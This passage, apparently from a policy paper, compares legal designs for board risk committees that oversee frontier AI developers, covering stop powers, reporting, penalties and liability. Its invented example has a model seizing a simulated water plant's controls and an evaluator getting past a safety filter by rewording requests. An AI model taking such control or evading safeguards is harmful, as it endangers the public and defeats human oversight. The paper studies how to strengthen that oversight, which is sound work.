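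The Code instead places the prohibition on the company. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it and assess the model again before going ahead, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. But managers can make that assessment themselves. A law could combine the two approaches by forbidding the company to proceed past a written limit until the committee agrees in writing. If the committee then failed to meet, the release would be delayed, whereas under a simple veto it would go ahead. The drawback is that directors would sometimes hold up a harmless model.

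### Reports and penalties

The Code is again the most detailed example for reporting rules. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale, including how the company decided to proceed. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. An American law could also require the report to include the committee's decision and any dissent. Directors may speak less freely if they expect a regulator to read the minutes, and lawyers may end up writing them. Requiring a short statement of the decision and the reasons for it, with full minutes available on request, would partly avoid these problems.

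Fines on the company are simple, but shareholders pay them, and they may have little effect on a very rich developer. The Federal Reserve has a stronger remedy: it can restrict the US business of a foreign bank that lacks the required committee. It must notify the bank first, and the bank then has 14 days to ask it to reconsider. An AI regulator could likewise block new releases until the developer had a working committee.

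Penalties on individuals get more attention from decision-makers. They usually suit executives better than directors, because executives control the information. A law could require the chief executive to certify that the committee received every report it was due, and penalize the executive for knowingly certifying falsely. It could also penalize directors for knowingly letting managers ignore a limit, which is close to what Wishnick suggested for banks.

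### Five texts side by side

| Choice | Regulation YY | The Accord | EU Code | AB 1054 | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Bank parents from $50 billion in assets | Six signatories | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Utilities that want a certificate | OpenAI |
| Board | The bank's parent | Not stated | The signatory's, or another independent body | The utility's | The nonprofit's |
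| Independence | Chair only | Required but undefined | Supervisory directors or an independent body | Not required | Chair stays off the company's board |
| Expertise | One member from large financial firms | Not stated | Not stated | Relevant safety experience | Training on directors' duties |
| Remit | Risk across the company | Controls in training and deployment | Development, release and use | Safety, undefined | Safety in development and deployment |
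| Information | Mainly the chief risk officer | Control teams and auditors | Internal and, where suitable, outside assurance | Not stated | Chair sees what company directors see |
| Power to stop | None | None stated | Company must stop if risk is unacceptable | None | Can halt releases; training unclear |
| Meetings | Quarterly and as needed | First one due by January 31, 2027, as an aim | Not stated | Not stated | Chair may attend company board meetings |
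| Government sees | Committee records | Nothing | Model and incident reports | Quarterly summary of recommendations | Notice of governance changes |
| If broken | Federal Reserve enforcement | No set penalty | Possible fines under the AI Act | No certificate | Court action by the states |

None of the five protects committee members from removal. The Accord is strongest on reporting lines, and OpenAI's agreements are strongest on the power to stop, so a drafter could take the best part of each and add little new.

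### Choosing a legal route

A federal statute could cover both listed and private developers and override a founder's voting rights. Because statutes are slow to change, Congress could write the committee's basic powers into the law and leave thresholds and deadlines to a regulator, as it did with banks. A state would have more trouble imposing the requirement. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2005 that California could not apply its own shareholder voting rules to a Delaware company, because the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs. A California law ordering Delaware companies to set up committees would be open to the same challenge. AB 1054 might avoid it by making the committee a condition of a benefit.

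Exchanges could enforce a listing standard with a severe penalty, delisting, and they have experience writing rules on independence. But a listing standard would not cover private developers, and exchanges may lack the authority to adopt one. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out a Nasdaq rule that required companies to have diverse directors or explain why they did not, holding that the rule had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. A standard on AI safety would probably need the backing of an act of Congress, which Rule 10A-3 had.

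If Congress required approval for advanced models, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would, a regulator could make the committee a condition of a license. It could adjust the condition for each developer and withdraw approval if the committee stopped working. But people could mistake the license for a finding of safety. When California renewed PG&E's safety certificate, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues PG&E Safety Certification* (2024) cautioned that the certificate did not confirm the utility had taken "all possible steps" to prevent wildfires. The release added that the certificate did not shield PG&E from liability, although the law does limit what a certified utility must repay the state's wildfire fund.

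Settlements can impose the strictest requirements, because a company in trouble will agree to terms it would otherwise fight. But they usually come after the harm, and each binds only one company. OpenAI's agreements with the two states are unusual in that officials had bargaining power before a disaster, because the company needed their consent to restructure.

A "comply or explain" rule would suit developers with unusual structures, such as Anthropic's trust, because they could explain why they have no risk committee instead of creating one. The Code works somewhat like this, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. Without a regulator to judge the explanations, though, a developer could avoid creating a committee by giving a weak one. The Accord's signatories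 have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, as Mascellino reported. They could use those meetings to write a common charter for their committees, which Congress could copy or improve.

### A dangerous finding nine days before release

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model on June 30. On June 21, its testers find that the model takes over the controls of a simulated water plant in 4 of 20 attempts. The company's written limit is 1 in 20. Engineers add a filter, and the model then fails in all 20 attempts at the same tasks. The board risk committee last met on May 15 and will not meet again until August 14.

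Under a bank-style clause, the chief risk officer must report emerging risks to the committee but has no deadline for reporting this one. Managers decide that the filter has solved the problem and release the model on time. The directors read about the finding 45 days later. A conscientious risk officer would have phoned the chair on June 21, and the full board could then have stopped the release, but the clause doesn't require the officer to report that quickly.

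Under the Accord's wording, the testers' team and the outside auditor report to the committee, again without a deadline. The auditor's task, as quoted in Free Press Journal, is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Even if the directors hear in time, the auditor could truthfully answer yes, because the tests found the danger and the filter blocked it. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problem, so its members can demand more evidence. But managers can reply that they have fixed it, and the text doesn't let the directors hold the release while the two sides argue.

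The third clause requires staff to tell the chair and an outside evaluator within 24 hours when a model crosses a written limit. The release then stops until the committee, which must meet within three days, approves it in writing. On June 24 the directors hear from the tester who ran the experiment as well as the head of product. They give the evaluator ten days, and on July 4 the evaluator reports that rewording the requests gets past the filter in 5 of 20 attempts. Engineers build a better safeguard, the evaluator fails to break it in 200 new attempts, and the model comes out on July 15.

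If each week of delay costs $50 million, those 15 days cost the company a little over $100 million. If the original filter had been sound, the committee could have allowed the release on July 5, and the company would have lost about $36 million to an unnecessary delay. A developer will remember an unnecessary delay, and its managers might respond by choosing easier tests so that no model ever crosses the limit, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its models. The clause should therefore require the committee's consent before anyone changes a limit or the test that measures it. Even then, the directors could look at the same evidence and approve the release.

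### Would a stop power drive good directors away?

One objection is that directors who can stop a release become managers. The law firm Perkins Coie, in a handbook for public companies, describes the usual division of work, in which the board makes fundamental decisions and evaluates key risks while executives run daily operations. Approving every model update would clearly be a job for executives. Deciding what to do about a model that has crossed a danger limit seems more like approving a large merger, which boards already do.

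Managers may take less care if they expect the committee to catch their mistakes. The law could reduce this risk by requiring an executive to sign a recommendation, with reasons, before the committee votes on a release. The executive would then share responsibility for the release even if the directors approved it.

Liability is a more serious worry. A director who receives an urgent warning can no longer claim ignorance, and ignoring it would be good evidence of bad faith. People the model harmed might also sue the directors who voted to release it, since American courts can hold directors personally liable for wrongs they take part in. But Delaware's business judgment rule protects a considered decision even if it turns out badly, and state law lets directors rely in good faith on experts' reports. A committee that meets, questions the testers and records its reasons is therefore in a safer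 legal position than one with no process.

Congress could add a safe harbor for committee members who delay or release a model in good faith. It should not protect anyone who hides a test result or knowingly lets managers ignore a limit. A broader safe harbor would make members easier to recruit but remove much of the pressure that Armour and Gordon wanted directors of dangerous companies to feel.

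The best evidence on recruitment comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave directors of listed companies more work and more legal risk. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that insurance premiums for directors and officers had doubled and directors' pay had risen, especially at smaller companies. Companies still found enough directors to make their boards larger and more independent, and frontier developers can easily afford the higher costs. Giving the committee real power may even attract some candidates, as it may have attracted Paul Christiano to OpenAI's committee.

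Developers would also need few committee members. A law that covered ten developers and required three members at each would call for 30 people, perhaps ten of them with deep technical knowledge. Conflicts of interest may be a bigger obstacle than fear of lawsuits, because many of those experts own shares in a developer and would face a large tax bill if they sold. Congress already lets federal officials defer that tax when they must sell shares to take a post, and it could offer these directors the same deferral.
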